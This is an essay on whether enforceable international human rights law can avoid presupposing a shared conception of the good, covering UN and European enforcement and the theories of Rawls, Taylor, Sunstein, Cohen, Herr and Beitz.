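# Whether enforceable global human rights law can avoid presupposing a shared conception of the good

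## What human rights law is and what it might presuppose

Human rights law gives people claims, chiefly against governments, to things such as life, a fair trial and freedom of religion. It consists of international treaties, national constitutions and statutes, and the decisions of the courts and committees that apply them. Almost none of the international law existed before the Second World War, and it now binds states whose citizens disagree about God, human nature and how to live. Lawyers and philosophers dispute whether such law can avoid presupposing a shared view of what makes a human life go well.

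Some human rights exist only as moral claims. In *Mind and Rights*, Mahlmann (2023) gives the example of Jews under the Third Reich, who in his view had a right to life even though many people around them thought otherwise. Other human rights are positivised, meaning that lawmakers have written them into a treaty, constitution or statute. A person who holds a positivised right can cite the text and may find an institution that has to respond.

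### From moral claim to enforceable law

On Mahlmann's account, people usually start from an intuition about a particular case, such as that this man should not have been beaten. They generalise it to other cases, extend it to all human beings and test it by impartial argument. They then press it as a political demand and, if they succeed, turn it into a norm that courts can apply.

In international law that last stage has several steps, and a right can stall at any of them. The United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) is an example of the first. Delegates from all regions drafted it, and the UN General Assembly proclaimed it "a common standard of achievement for all peoples and all nations". It is a resolution, not a treaty, so no state ratified it, and it set up no court. Its legal effect has come mostly through later instruments, and more than seventy human rights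 treaties refer to it in their preambles.

A treaty binds the states that consent to it. In 1966 the General Assembly adopted two treaties that cover most of what is in the Declaration. The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) deals with matters such as life, torture, detention and fair trial, and the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) with work, health, education and living standards. Almost every state has joined them. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 175 parties to the first and 173 to the second as of 30 April 2026.

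Ratification alone does little to protect someone in police custody, so Article 2 of the civil and political Covenant requires each party to pass the laws needed to protect the rights, give victims an effective remedy even when the violator is an official, and make sure its authorities enforce that remedy. This makes national courts the main enforcers. But some states have not made the Covenant part of their own law, and the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the Covenant, can only invite them to consider doing so, in wording quoted by the Danish Institute for Human Rights.

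The Committee works mainly through reports from states. According to UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, a state submits its first report a year after joining and later ones at the Committee's request, usually every four years. The experts reply with "concluding observations", which list concerns and recommendations. Individuals can also complain to the Committee, but only against a state that has separately accepted the Covenant's Optional Protocol.

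A successful complainant to the Human Rights Committee receives a document called the Committee's "Views". The Committee's *General Comment No. 33 on Obligations of States Parties* (2009) concedes that its function is not, as such, that of a judicial body, but states that the Views authoritatively determine what the Covenant requires and that states must cooperate in good faith. It also reports that some states have rejected Views in whole or in part, and that most have no legislation for receiving them into domestic law. The Committee's sanction is to name the state publicly in its annual report to the General Assembly.

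### Strong enforcement for some, weak enforcement for most

Europe has gone further. The parties to the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), usually called the European Convention, created the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg to help them collectively enforce "certain of the rights" in the Universal Declaration. Anyone who claims to be the victim of a violation by a party can apply to the Court after trying the national courts. The state must abide by the Court's final judgment, and the Committee of Ministers, made up of government representatives, supervises how it does so. If a state refuses to comply, the Committee can send the case back to the Court by a two-thirds vote.

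Even in this system, many judgments go years without being fully implemented. The Council of Europe's *Widespread progress implementing European Court of Human Rights rulings, but challenges remain*, published in March 2026, reports that the Committee of Ministers closed 949 cases in 2025, up from 894 the year before. Over 500 "leading" cases, which often call for new laws or practices, had been pending for more than five years. Aravot (2026), an Armenian news outlet, cited the same annual report as recording 921 new cases in 2025 and 3,889 cases still awaiting full implementation. Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022, remains legally obliged to carry out the relevant judgments but does not take part in the supervision.

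The contrast with the UN system is still large. A resident of France who loses in the national courts can obtain a judgment that binds France. A resident of a country that has accepted only the Covenant and its Optional Protocol can obtain Views, which the government may ignore with some embarrassment. If a government has accepted the Covenant alone, the individual cannot complain to the Committee at all. Economic and social rights raise a further doubt about what a person can demand. Shestack (1998), in *The Philosophic Foundations of Human Rights*, asked whether rights to health, fair wages or paid holidays are claims that individuals can realistically assert or only goals, and who bears the matching duties.

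A shortage of money widens the gap in enforcement. The UN human rights office in Geneva, whose staff first handle complaints to the Committee, carried out 5,000 monitoring missions in 2025, down from 11,000 in 2024, according to Swissinfo's *Budget cuts hit the underfunded UN Human Rights Office* (2026). It also scaled back or ended its presence in 17 countries. Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) blames the shortage on governments that pay their UN dues late or not at all, including the United States and China, which together owe nearly half of the contributions. Most of the world's human rights are therefore only partly enforceable.

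### The right and the good

A conception of the good is a view of what makes a human life go well or what is worth pursuing. Philosophers separate questions about the good from questions about the right, which concern how people may treat one another and what each can demand. A nun and a mountaineer probably have different conceptions of the good, and the mountaineer may think prayer is a waste of time. They can still agree on a question of right, such as that the police must not break up a religious service.

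The two kinds of question are hard to keep apart. Every right is a right to something, as Mahlmann observes, and protecting that thing would make no sense unless it mattered to people. The right to life protects human life, for example, and the right to free speech protects unhindered expression. Mahlmann calls these things "goods", a term he uses loosely for anything of value to human beings. Many goods never become rights. Love is one of the most important, but nobody can love on command, so nobody can have a duty to love. Other goods are too trivial, such as Mahlmann's example of having strawberry cake delivered to the office every day. Anyone who draws up a list of rights therefore has to choose among goods, and a critic can ask for the reason behind the choice. Philosophers dispute how much of a conception of the good that reason must contain, and some doubt that the law needs to supply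 such a reason.

Accounts of the good vary in how much they claim. A thin account is a short claim about human beings or their needs that many worldviews could accept, such as that people need food and do badly under constant threat of violence. A thick account is a full view of human nature and value, such as a religion's or a philosophical tradition's. Shestack finds a strong basis for human worth in one part of a thick account, the belief that God made human beings in his own image. But he cautions that equality seems to follow from a common creation while the freedom to live as one prefers does not, and that most religions put more weight on duties than on rights. People who share a thick account may still disagree about which rights it supports.

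In *Overlapping Consensus and Human Rights*, Fenton (2008) takes a position between the two. She grounds human rights in "a robust, if limited, conception of what is good for human beings". She restricts this conception to the interests people have in a minimally decent life, and uses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities to fill it out. Her account covers much less than a religion does but commits people who hold it to more than a list of legal rules would, so the thinness of a conception of the good is best treated as a matter of degree.

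### Four senses of "presuppose"

Much of the dispute depends on which of four things someone means by the claim that human rights law presupposes a shared conception of the good.

The claim that human rights law presupposes a shared conception of the good can be read in four ways. On the causal reading, states adopted the law because they already shared such a conception. Historians can test this against drafting records and votes. On the justificatory reading, the reasons for having the law are sound only if some conception of the good is sound, which is a question for philosophical argument. On the interpretive reading, judges and committees cannot settle what the words cover without drawing on a conception of the good. Their decisions are the evidence for or against this. On the motivational reading, governments and officials keep the rules only where they share the values behind them,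 which research on compliance can test.

Human rights law might presuppose a shared conception of the good in one sense but not in another. If every government ratified a treaty against torture to please a trading partner, the treaty would not depend on shared values in the causal sense. The best justification for banning torture might still rest on a claim about what suffering does to a human life. Mahlmann holds that no cause of the emergence of human rights, whether social, economic or evolutionary, has any bearing on whether they are justified. Similarly, a prison governor who obeys the ban only for fear of dismissal does not depend on shared values in the motivational sense, but his indifference does not weaken the argument for the ban.

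The European Convention illustrates the opposite combination. In its preamble, the signatory governments described themselves as "like-minded", with "a common heritage of political traditions, ideals, freedom and the rule of law". If they meant it, shared values helped to cause the treaty, but people without that heritage may also have reason to accept the rights in it. A political heritage is also narrower than a conception of the good, since Catholics, socialists and liberals could all claim this one.

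The word "shared" needs the same care. If a court relies on a conception of the good that half the population rejects, the law presupposes a conception in the interpretive sense, but not a shared one. For the people who reject it, this is arguably worse than a law that correctly presupposes agreement.

### The right to life

The right to life appears in all the main texts, and few people oppose it in general terms. But the answer to whether it presupposes a shared conception of the good is different in each of the four senses.

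The preamble of the Universal Declaration gives "barbarous acts which have outraged the conscience of mankind" as one reason for adopting it. People can agree that mass murder is evil without agreeing on what a good life contains. The preamble also gives practical reasons, such as promoting friendly relations between nations and avoiding the danger that tyranny will drive people to rebellion. Governments may have had reasons for their votes that they did not declare in public, but on its face the preamble does not support the view that a shared conception of the good produced the rights in the Declaration.

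The texts are less clear about what grounds the right. In the preamble of the civil and political Covenant, the parties state that the rights "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person", and Article 6 calls the right to life "inherent". The parties do not define dignity in the preamble, so a believer can read it as the mark of God, and an atheist as the worth of a being that can reason and suffer. The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, its 2018 guidance on the right to life, offers two grounds: the right is precious for its own sake, and people need it to enjoy all their other rights. The first is a claim about value, though one that a great many worldviews could accept. The second requires very little agreement about the good.

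Article 6 also leaves open whom the right to life covers. It protects "every human being" without settling whether that includes a foetus. In its guidance, the Committee tells states to provide access to abortion where the woman's life and health are at risk, or where carrying the pregnancy to term would cause her substantial pain or suffering, and not to punish women who have abortions. It reasons throughout from the woman's rights and does not say in that passage what the foetus is. Someone who believes that a human being exists from conception will object that the Committee has still taken a position, because its reasoning works only if the foetus has no right to life or a weaker one. Strictly, this dispute is about who counts rather than what makes a life go well, but people tend to settle both questions from the same thick account of the good.

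Assisted dying bears more directly on the good, since it raises the question of whether a life in severe pain is still worth having. The Committee left that question open. It acknowledged that personal autonomy is important to dignity and told states to prevent suicides. It neither required nor forbade laws that allow doctors to assist dying, but asked states with such laws to adopt strong safeguards. The drafters of the Covenant had treated the death penalty similarly, restricting it to "the most serious crimes" in countries that had not abolished it. Interpreters can therefore sometimes avoid choosing between conceptions of the good, but the abortion passage suggests that they cannot always do so. The right to life is also not absolute. The Committee accepts that some killings, such as those in self-defence, may be lawful, and judges them partly by whether the force was proportionate.

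A state may comply with human rights law because its officials believe that killing is wrong, or because they fear their own courts, a judgment from Strasbourg, the loss of allies or a revolt at home. Shestack argues that people who understand the moral reasons for human rights law are more faithful to it, and that this matters most where formal enforcement is lacking. The argument is plausible, but the figures on closed and pending cases cannot confirm it, because they don't distinguish a government that changes its police rules out of conviction from one that does so to end an embarrassing case. Russia's conduct since 2022 shows only that a state can still have a legal duty after it is no longer willing to perform it.

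A legal order for advanced AI would raise the question more sharply, because its members would have to agree on which harms no country may risk and which freedoms governments may restrict to prevent them. Countries that disagree about assisted dying can each keep their own law, but leaving these decisions about AI to each country would defeat the purpose, because a country that permits a dangerous system may expose all the others to it.

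## The view that people can agree on rights without agreeing on reasons

People can support the same right for different reasons. A Catholic may oppose torture because human beings bear the image of God, and a Buddhist because it breaks a duty of non-violence. Both can support a treaty that bans torture and leaves out the reasons. On this view, people may justify human rights law by appealing to a substantive conception of the good, but they do not all need the same justification.

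### UNESCO's inquiry and Article 1

The best-known evidence for this view comes from an inquiry by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Julian Huxley, its first director-general, wanted the agency to help develop a "world philosophy". The anthropologist Mark Goodale recounts how Huxley pursued this aim in *Seventy-year-old views that remain contemporary* (2018). In March and April 1947, UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires on the philosophical basis of human rights and received about sixty replies. A committee of eight experts met in Paris that June and in August sent its conclusions to the UN Commission on Human Rights, which was drafting the Universal Declaration.

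UNESCO published thirty of the replies in 1949, with an introduction by the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. He reported that people with opposed worldviews had agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why", a remark that the political philosopher Joshua Cohen quotes in *Minimalism About Human Rights*. Maritain was certain that his own justification was the only true one, but he thought he could still agree on practical matters with people who were just as certain of theirs.

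Some later writers took the inquiry to show that every culture already contains the principles of human rights. Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary* traces most references to the inquiry to Mary Ann Glendon's *A World Made New* (2001), which relied on the 1949 volume. Goodale then searched archives in Paris, Chicago and Houston and found 22 more replies, along with letters from people who had refused to take part. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined because he thought the era of general resolutions about liberty was over. Many on the left regarded human rights as an obsolete eighteenth-century idea. The British critic Herbert Read replied, but only to express doubt that the words "rights" and "freedoms" could pass from one country to another without misunderstanding.

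The sample was also narrow. Sixty replies from people UNESCO had chosen could not have established what all cultures believe. Huxley himself solicited the replies of the Indian writers Humayun Kabir and S. V. Puntambekar to broaden the inquiry, according to *Letters to the Contrary*. The 1949 volume left out a statement by the American anthropologist Melville Herskovits that challenged the claim that human rights were universal. The American Anthropological Association published the statement as its own.

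The inquiry did not shape the Declaration either. Most members of the Commission on Human Rights apparently did not know that UNESCO was conducting it, and some were angry when they found out. At a closed session in December 1947, the Commission voted eight to four, with one abstention, not to distribute the report to member states or use it in the drafting. Maritain's remark describes a possible kind of agreement, but the inquiry is poor evidence that such an agreement produced the Declaration.

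The drafting of Article 1 is better evidence, because the delegates chose to leave the reasons out. Early drafts contained the phrase "endowed by nature" and a statement that God created human beings in his own image, according to *The Uncertain Foundations of Human Rights*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. The delegates dropped both on the recommendation of China's representative, P. C. Chang, who argued that a universal declaration should no more import the ideals of the Christian West than those of China. They left believers and everyone else to work out how the rights fitted their own philosophy and, as Cohen points out, did not reject belief in God or natural law as false.

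The delegates still made some claims about human beings in the final text of Article 1, which describes them as "born free and equal in dignity and rights" and "endowed with reason and conscience". De Baets (2026), in *View of the past in UDHR*, calls the Declaration "marked but not determined by natural law", which seems fair. The Japanese legal scholar Yasuaki Onuma objected that "dignity" was a favourite term of the same Western philosophy that produced human rights, and proposed replacing it with "the pursuit of spiritual as well as material well-being". The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, worries that "well-being" may be too vague. He doubts that people need to agree on a word for their deepest values, provided they agree on how to behave.

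### Rawls, Taylor and Sunstein

Three writers have explained in more detail how such an agreement could work. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls described one within a single democratic society, which he called an overlapping consensus. *Overlapping consensus view of human rights* (2022), by the philosopher Ranjoo Seodu Herr, explains that political principles are first set out in terms that do not rely on any religion or philosophy of life. Citizens then consider whether they can accept these principles from within their own worldview. Rawls compared the principles to a module, a self-contained part that fits into many different wholes.

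People can support the same political principles without giving up their different worldviews, though the principles follow more closely from some worldviews than from others. A follower of Kant may be able to deduce them from Kant's moral philosophy. A utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being, cannot deduce them, but may accept them as the best workable approximation because nobody knows enough to calculate the consequences of every law. Someone who believes in many separate values may support the principles because they judge that political values outweigh the others when they conflict.

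Rawls cared about this because he wanted the principles to last. Suppose two religious groups tolerate each other only because neither can win a civil war. That is a modus vivendi, and if one group becomes much larger, it no longer has a reason to tolerate the other. In an overlapping consensus, the larger group's own faith would give it a moral reason to go on tolerating the smaller one. Rawls's theory is therefore partly about motivation, since he expected people to keep to principles they could honestly endorse even after the balance of power had changed.

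Taylor asks whether the same could happen between civilisations. He separates the norms that govern behaviour from two things that came with them in the West. One is a legal form, in which a protection belongs to an individual. Saying "I have a right to life" claims more than saying it is wrong to kill me, because I can help to enforce a right and, in principle, waive it. The other is a philosophy in which individuals come before society and government depends on their consent. When Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, complained that Western rights dissolve communities, he was attacking the legal form and the philosophy together. Taylor thinks a society could adopt either without the other, although he suspects that both would need to change.

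Taylor's main example is Buddhism in Thailand. Reformers there have supported democracy and human rights by appealing to non-violence and to each person's responsibility for their own enlightenment. This reasoning is very different from John Locke's theory of natural rights, but someone who wants to keep coercion to a minimum will reject many of the same government abuses. The Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), a summary of the workshop where Taylor presented his paper, reports that Buddhist reverence for life and Western humanism both support human life and dignity, on very different philosophical grounds.

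The example depends on how Buddhists interpret their tradition as well as on what they already believe. Tavivat Puntarigvivat, in *Toward a Buddhist Social Ethics*, notes that critics see Buddhism as mainly concerned with personal salvation. He argues that Buddhists need to reinterpret traditional ideas of moral conduct and build them into a theory of social ethics. A Thai Buddhist who rejects this project might still oppose killing but see no need for courts that enforce rights against the state.

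In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a kind of agreement looser than an overlapping consensus. His main example is judges who agree on the result of a case, and perhaps on a narrow rule to explain it, but not on any general theory. One judge may value free speech because it helps voters and another because it lets people express themselves, yet both may conclude that the police cannot arrest a woman for criticising the mayor. They can write a judgment that mentions neither theory, and some judges may not have a theory at all.

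Sunstein saw several advantages in this. Judges are short of time and are not trained philosophers, so a narrow ruling is often the best they can produce. Such a ruling also avoids officially rejecting the losing side's deepest convictions, and it lets later judges adapt the law as opinions change. He also recognised the reverse kind of agreement, in which people accept an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" but disagree about particular cases. A human rights treaty is mostly of this kind, since governments accept general wording first and dispute what it covers later.

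### A short list or a short justification

If the parties to a treaty disagree about almost everything, their list of rights seems likely to be very short. The Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff argued that human rights can win universal assent only as "a definition of the minimal conditions for any life at all". He held that the first priority is to stop torture, beatings, killings and rape, and he called this the most we can hope for.

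Cohen thinks Ignatieff's argument conflates two claims. *Substantive minimalism* is the claim that the list of rights should be short and should mainly protect people against physical attack. *Justificatory minimalism* is the claim that the public case for human rights should not depend on any particular religion or philosophy. Cohen accepts only justificatory minimalism, and denies that a short list follows from it.

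One way to find rights that everybody can accept is to look for what existing moral traditions already have in common. Cohen concedes that this would probably turn up little beyond bodily security. He also doubts that the method is well defined, since Catholics disagree with one another about what Catholicism requires, and Muslims about what Islam requires. He proposes to start instead with the political question of what standards every society should meet in its treatment of its members. The people answering it would know that many moral traditions exist but would not tailor their answer to any of them.

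His own answer is that a society must treat everyone under its rule as a member, which means giving their interests due weight both in how it makes decisions and in what it decides. If the purpose of human rights is to secure this membership, the list will include rights to education, work and political participation as well as a ban on torture. It will then be closer to the Universal Declaration than to Ignatieff's list.

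Each tradition then has to justify the standards in its own terms. Cohen sketches a Confucian justification, which starts from the idea that people are first of all parents, children, rulers or subjects with duties to one another. Someone who is enslaved, starving or at risk of arbitrary arrest cannot reliably carry out these duties, so she can demand the protection she needs to fulfil them. She does not have to think of herself as an independent individual who chooses her own goals. Cohen claims only that Confucians could develop a doctrine of human rights without abandoning their basic ideas, not that the classical texts already contain one.

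Cohen also gives reasons why human rights should demand less than full liberal justice. Societies should have some freedom to govern themselves, citizens can have a duty to obey laws that are not perfectly just, and outsiders should tolerate reasonable differences. An Islamic democracy that restricted who could hold office might therefore be unjust without violating human rights. But none of these reasons justifies limiting human rights to physical security. Self-government, for instance, requires some procedure for representing people's interests, which is more than Ignatieff's minimum.

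Cohen's position is more demanding than Maritain's. Maritain's participants would not say why they accepted the rights, while Cohen gives a public reason, membership, and asks followers of each tradition to supply a deeper one in private. His reason is thin, but it still has opponents. Cohen mentions the Egyptian Islamist Sayyid Qutb, whose ideas about the absolute unity of existence seem to leave little room for basic human rights. Cohen's justification may therefore require rejecting Qutb's views, even though it does not require choosing between Confucianism and Catholicism.

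### The same right, applied differently

The main objection to all these accounts is that people's reasons for accepting a right affect how far they think it extends. Suppose everyone accepts a right to freedom of religion, a liberal because people should be able to choose and revise their beliefs, and a devout believer because forced worship has no value in the eyes of God. They will agree that the police must not march anyone to a mosque or a church, but they may well disagree about a missionary who tries to persuade people to leave the majority religion. The liberal has reason to protect the missionary, who is offering people a choice. The believer's reason does not obviously cover this case, because the state could silence the missionary without forcing anyone to worship.

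There are real examples of this disagreement. Herr reports an interpretation of Islamic law on which people may hold beliefs that contradict the majority's, as long as they do not express them in public to convert others. Under an older Catholic doctrine that Cohen describes, human dignity consisted in holding to what is true and good, so a person in error had no right to spread the error. A Catholic who held this doctrine and a modern liberal could both have signed a declaration in favour of human dignity while disagreeing about whether a Protestant may preach.

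Taylor raises a similar difficulty when he notes that Locke had to call some rights "inalienable" to prevent their owners from giving them up. If my life belongs to me, I may be able to waive my right to it, but if it belongs to God, I probably cannot. The two views support the same law against murder but different laws on assisted dying.

Jack Donnelly, an American scholar of human rights, accepts this kind of disagreement. According to *Neither Relative nor Universal* (2008), a critical response to his work, he claims fairly strong universality for the basic concepts of human rights but allows more variation in how people understand and implement them. That may be enough for a declaration, but it is less satisfactory for enforceable law, because the missionary needs to know whether he will go to prison, and agreement on the concept of religious freedom does not settle that.

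One reply, suggested by Sunstein's work, is that judges can often agree about the missionary even if they cannot agree about religion. They might notice that the state allows political parties to hand out leaflets, and conclude that it has no good reason to treat religious leaflets differently. Lawyers routinely use such comparisons, which settle many disputes, but they work only where the judges see the cases as similar. A judge who believes that losing one's faith is far worse than changing one's vote will not accept the comparison. If the judges then split, the majority has to decide which difference matters, and it relies on a theory to do so even if it leaves that theory out of the judgment.

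Cohen could instead ask whether the missionary's society treats him as a member if it forbids him to preach. Both sides could accept that question, but they would probably disagree about the answer, because the believer may think that protecting the community's faith serves the interests of all its members, including the missionary. Cohen's standard requires a society to attend to the good of its members "on some reasonable conception of that good", and the two sides disagree partly about which conceptions are reasonable.

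A more hopeful reply is that people revise their views after they have agreed. The best example is the Catholic Church. At the Second Vatican Council, which ended in 1965, it gave up the doctrine that error has no rights and accepted religious freedom on principle. It now held that human dignity requires freedom from coercion in the search for truth. Cohen emphasises that the Church presented the change as a better understanding of what its tradition had always held about the human person, not as a concession to modern politics. He outlines a comparable argument within Islam. Muslims who distinguish God's law from fallible human interpretations of it, and who leave the final judgment of belief to God, have a religious reason to protect people they consider mistaken.

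Revision can therefore narrow disagreements that looked permanent. But the Council reached its position seventeen years after the UN adopted the Declaration, and a court cannot wait that long to decide a case. Traditions may also not converge. In Cohen's examples they all move towards a standard he already supports, and someone who rejects that standard could reasonably ask why liberals should not revise their views too. Taylor saw a related danger, and advised campaigners for gender equality not to present equality as a radical break with the past, in case they provoked a fundamentalist backlash.

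Who takes part also matters. At the workshop on Taylor's paper, the political scientist Donald Emmerson observed that authoritarian states leave little room for such an open discussion. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Unforced Consensus and Dialogue* (1997) likewise left open who the partners in the dialogue should be. A government can announce that its national culture rejects some right while imprisoning the citizens who would disagree. An agreement reached under those conditions would be forced, and a refusal to agree would be weak evidence about the culture.

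Some theorists do not regard continuing disagreement as a failure. Hoover, in *Rereading the UDHR*, favours an "agonistic" approach, in which human rights are contentious claims that people use to challenge authority. This fits how many social movements behave, but it does not help a judge who has to decide which of two contentious claims the law supports.

### Herr's defence

Herr gives the most developed recent defence of this view. She starts from *The Law of Peoples* (1999), in which Rawls extended his theory to relations between societies and proposed a short list of human rights. These are rights to life, including the means of subsistence; to liberty, including freedom from slavery and some freedom of conscience; to property; and to the similar treatment of similar cases. Rawls never explicitly said that an overlapping consensus would support these rights internationally. Herr reconstructs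 that argument for him, and it needs two premises.

The first is that liberal societies should accept some non-liberal ones as equals. These are peaceful societies that secure the rights on the list and take every member's basic interests into account, but do not see their members as free and equal individuals. Critics suspect that people who willingly accept a lower status in such a society, especially women, have been brainwashed. Herr answers with ethnographic studies of Islamist women in Egypt and Morocco. The Egyptian women held public meetings in mosques for the first time in the country's history and taught religion there, although they were not allowed to teach men. The Moroccan women campaigned against secular feminists and argued from Islamic texts that men and women are equal members of the faith. Herr concludes that these women act on considered convictions even though they do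 not aim at personal autonomy.

The studies undermine the assumption that a woman who embraces a conservative religion must have been duped. But Herr selected movements whose members joined willingly, and she excludes women under Taliban rule because most of them did not. So the evidence shows that willing membership is possible, but not how common it is in any state.

Her second premise is that the listed rights can form a module within non-liberal worldviews, which she tests on Islam. The Qur'an describes human beings as God's deputies on earth, and medieval Muslim jurists held that the law should protect religion, life, intellect, lineage or honour, and property. Drawing on the Islamic legal scholar Khaled Abou El Fadl, Herr argues that present-day Muslims can develop these ideas into individual rights. They would support the rights much as the utilitarian does in Rawls's scheme, as a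 workable approximation to values they already hold. She does not claim that they can deduce the rights from the texts. She acknowledges that Islamic law as historically practised condoned violations of these rights, and that her argument concerns only what the doctrine could support.

The philosopher Peter Jones argued that whatever all worldviews have in common would be too meagre to be worth having. Herr replies that the consensus only has to include societies that meet a minimum standard of decency. This avoids a meaningless list but makes the argument circular, because securing the listed rights is part of the standard, so every society that passes supports them. Herr recognises this and tries to escape it with her argument about Islam. That argument succeeds only to the extent that Muslims, and followers of the other worldviews she leaves for later work, would actually accept the interpretation.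 The rule against seeking converts also suggests that disagreement about scope remains even with a list this short.

David Miller, another political philosopher, objected that an overlapping consensus would not support rights meant to promote autonomy. Herr agrees but does not regard this as a weakness. She thinks a longer list would alienate non-liberal societies and leave their compliance dependent on the balance of power. But the Covenants that most states have joined go well beyond Rawls's list. The civil and political Covenant, for example, protects political participation and peaceful assembly. If Herr is right, people can support a core of human rights for their own different reasons, but much of the existing law needs some other justification.

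## The view that rights are whatever legal and political practice makes them

Some theorists start from human rights treaties and the politics around them rather than from what worldviews have in common. John Rawls, Charles Beitz and Joseph Raz define human rights by their role in international politics, where a violation can give outsiders a reason to act against a government. Norberto Bobbio, Luigi Ferrajoli and Allen Buchanan focus on positivised rights, which are valid because lawmakers enacted them. If either approach succeeds, a lawyer could define human rights without first saying what makes a life go well.

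### Rawls and the limits of toleration

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls asks what foreign policy a just liberal society should adopt, and he gives human rights three roles. A society has to secure them to count as decent. Other societies have no justification for using sanctions or war to force change on a society that secures them. Human rights also limit the differences that societies must tolerate in one another, so a government cannot defend slavery as a national tradition.

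Rawls limits human rights to "a special class of urgent rights" because violating them may justify sanctions and, in grave cases, war. From the Universal Declaration, he counts Articles 3 to 18 as human rights proper, including the rights to life, a fair trial and freedom of religion, though he adds that some questions of interpretation remain. He describes Article 1, on freedom and equality, as a liberal aspiration, and says the rights to social security and equal pay seem to presuppose particular kinds of institutions. He leaves out Articles 19 to 21, on free expression, assembly and political participation. A government that held no elections could therefore break Article 21 without violating a human right in Rawls's sense, though to count as decent it would still have to consult its people and answer their objections.

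Rawls illustrates decency with an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan. Its government does not treat all citizens as equals, but it tolerates religious minorities, consults each group through representatives and has to reply to dissent, which has already led to reforms in women's rights. Rawls argues that Kazanistan would accept the same international rules as a liberal country. He imagines representatives of each society choosing the rules without knowing facts that would let them favour their own side. Those from decent societies do not want aggressive wars, and they care about security, trade and their people's human rights, so they choose as liberals would. But much of this follows from how Rawls defines a decent society, which is the same circularity that Herr tried to escape with her argument about Islam.

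Rawls has another argument that depends less on the definition. A slave economy relies on commands backed by force, so the slaves obey but do not cooperate. If a government regularly violates the rights on his list, its people are in much the same position. Human rights are therefore necessary for any system of social cooperation. Like the Confucian in Cohen's sketch, someone who thinks of people first as members of families, guilds or religious communities can accept this. Rawls does not deny that human beings have equal worth in the eyes of God, or that some special moral or intellectual power entitles them to rights, but his argument does not depend on either belief.

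If Rawls is right, the justification of human rights presupposes that a society should be a system of cooperation and not of command, but it does not presuppose a shared religion or philosophy of human nature. The claim about cooperation is a claim about the right, and a committed slaveholder would reject it. Rawls also draws on the good when he explains why liberals should tolerate decent societies. He says it is surely good for people to be attached to their own culture and to take part in its public life, and he calls self-determination an important good for a people. A woman who experiences her culture mainly as a set of restrictions might not agree. So Rawls relies on a thin account of the good, at least to explain why the list of human rights should stop where it does.

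Rawls's account also presupposes a conception of the good in the interpretive sense. He says a decent society must allow enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought, but may reserve certain public positions for one religion. Article 18 of the Universal Declaration protects the freedom to change one's religion, and Article 16 gives men and women equal rights in marriage. If a decent society may restrict these rights, the articles mean much less than they seem to; otherwise Kazanistan, his imagined example of such a society, might have to change more than he suggests. Rawls leaves such questions open, and answering them would require a view of how much religious freedom is enough.

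Catherine Audard describes objections to Rawls from two sides. Some critics think he permits too many restrictions on human rights because he separates how a society treats its members from how it treats other societies. Cultural relativists such as John Gray and Barry Hindess object that he extends liberal ideas of justice to a world that is not liberal.

Rawls's answer to the first group is partly practical. He expects contempt from liberal societies to cause bitterness, and respect to make reform more likely. He also concedes that if history showed non-liberal governments to be always or nearly always oppressive, that would make the case for liberal democracy. He would not deny the relativists' claim that his theory comes from liberalism, since he says so openly. He asks only whether decent societies could reasonably accept the result. His main example of such a society is imaginary, though,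 so he can only predict its acceptance and cannot cite it as evidence.

### Beitz and Raz

The American political theorist Charles Beitz thinks Rawls's list of human rights is too short. In *Human rights as a common concern* (2001), he argued against theorists who want to limit human rights to what they regard as concerns common to all societies. International practice covers a broad range of human rights, and Beitz thinks a theory should explain that practice before trying to narrow it.

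He developed this into a full account in *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009). On his definition, which *Beitz and the Problem with a State-Focused Approach to Human Rights* quotes, human rights protect "urgent individual interests against certain predictable dangers" that people typically face in a world of states. In what he calls a two-level model, each state has the main responsibility for protecting the people who live in it. If it fails, this becomes a matter of international concern, and outsiders have a reason to respond, with measures ranging from assistance to intervention. For example, if a government closes every school for girls, it fails in its own duty, and other states or international organisations may then criticise it, pay for informal classes or impose sanctions.

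Angelina Ling's *Book Review* of the work sets out Beitz's three tests for whether something should be a human right. First, the interest the right would protect must be important both to a reasonable person who would benefit and to a reasonable person who might have to protect it. Second, the interest must face a predictable danger that states can reduce by law or policy. Third, there must be outsiders with the means and some reason to act if the state fails.

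Beitz also rejects the search for an overlapping consensus. Ling reports that he thinks consensus theories tend to enforce the beliefs of a culture's dominant group and support fewer rights than international law already contains. He finds appeals to self-determination less persuasive than Rawls does, because a society's institutions may not represent everyone in it.

Beitz's justification of human rights therefore avoids one important way of presupposing a shared conception of the good, because he does not derive all human rights from a single value or a view of human nature. But he still needs to say which interests are urgent. Ling objects that Beitz's "reasonable" person is not a neutral judge, since what people consider reasonable depends on their society and its history. Such a standard can therefore be biased against some groups.

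Beitz's partial answer is that an interest can be urgent even if not everyone has it, as long as we can recognise it as important in a wide range of ordinary lives. An atheist may have no wish to go on a pilgrimage, for example, but she can see that a ban on pilgrimages would be a serious loss to many people. Beitz therefore needs less agreement, but this answer helps less when people disagree about whether an interest deserves protection at all. A young man may have an interest in leaving his parents' religion, for instance, while his parents think he should be talked out of it.

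Beitz's treatment of democracy raises a different problem. According to Ling, Beitz thinks that political rights should advance collective self-determination, and that they require democratic institutions only where nothing else would secure it. But the civil and political Covenant gives citizens a right to vote in genuine periodic elections. If practice determines what human rights are, this already seems to be one of them. Beitz can reply that he is judging one part of the practice by the purpose of the whole. That is a reasonable way to interpret a practice, but states did not set out that purpose in agreed terms, so he has to choose the one that makes best sense of the practice, and that choice is partly moral.

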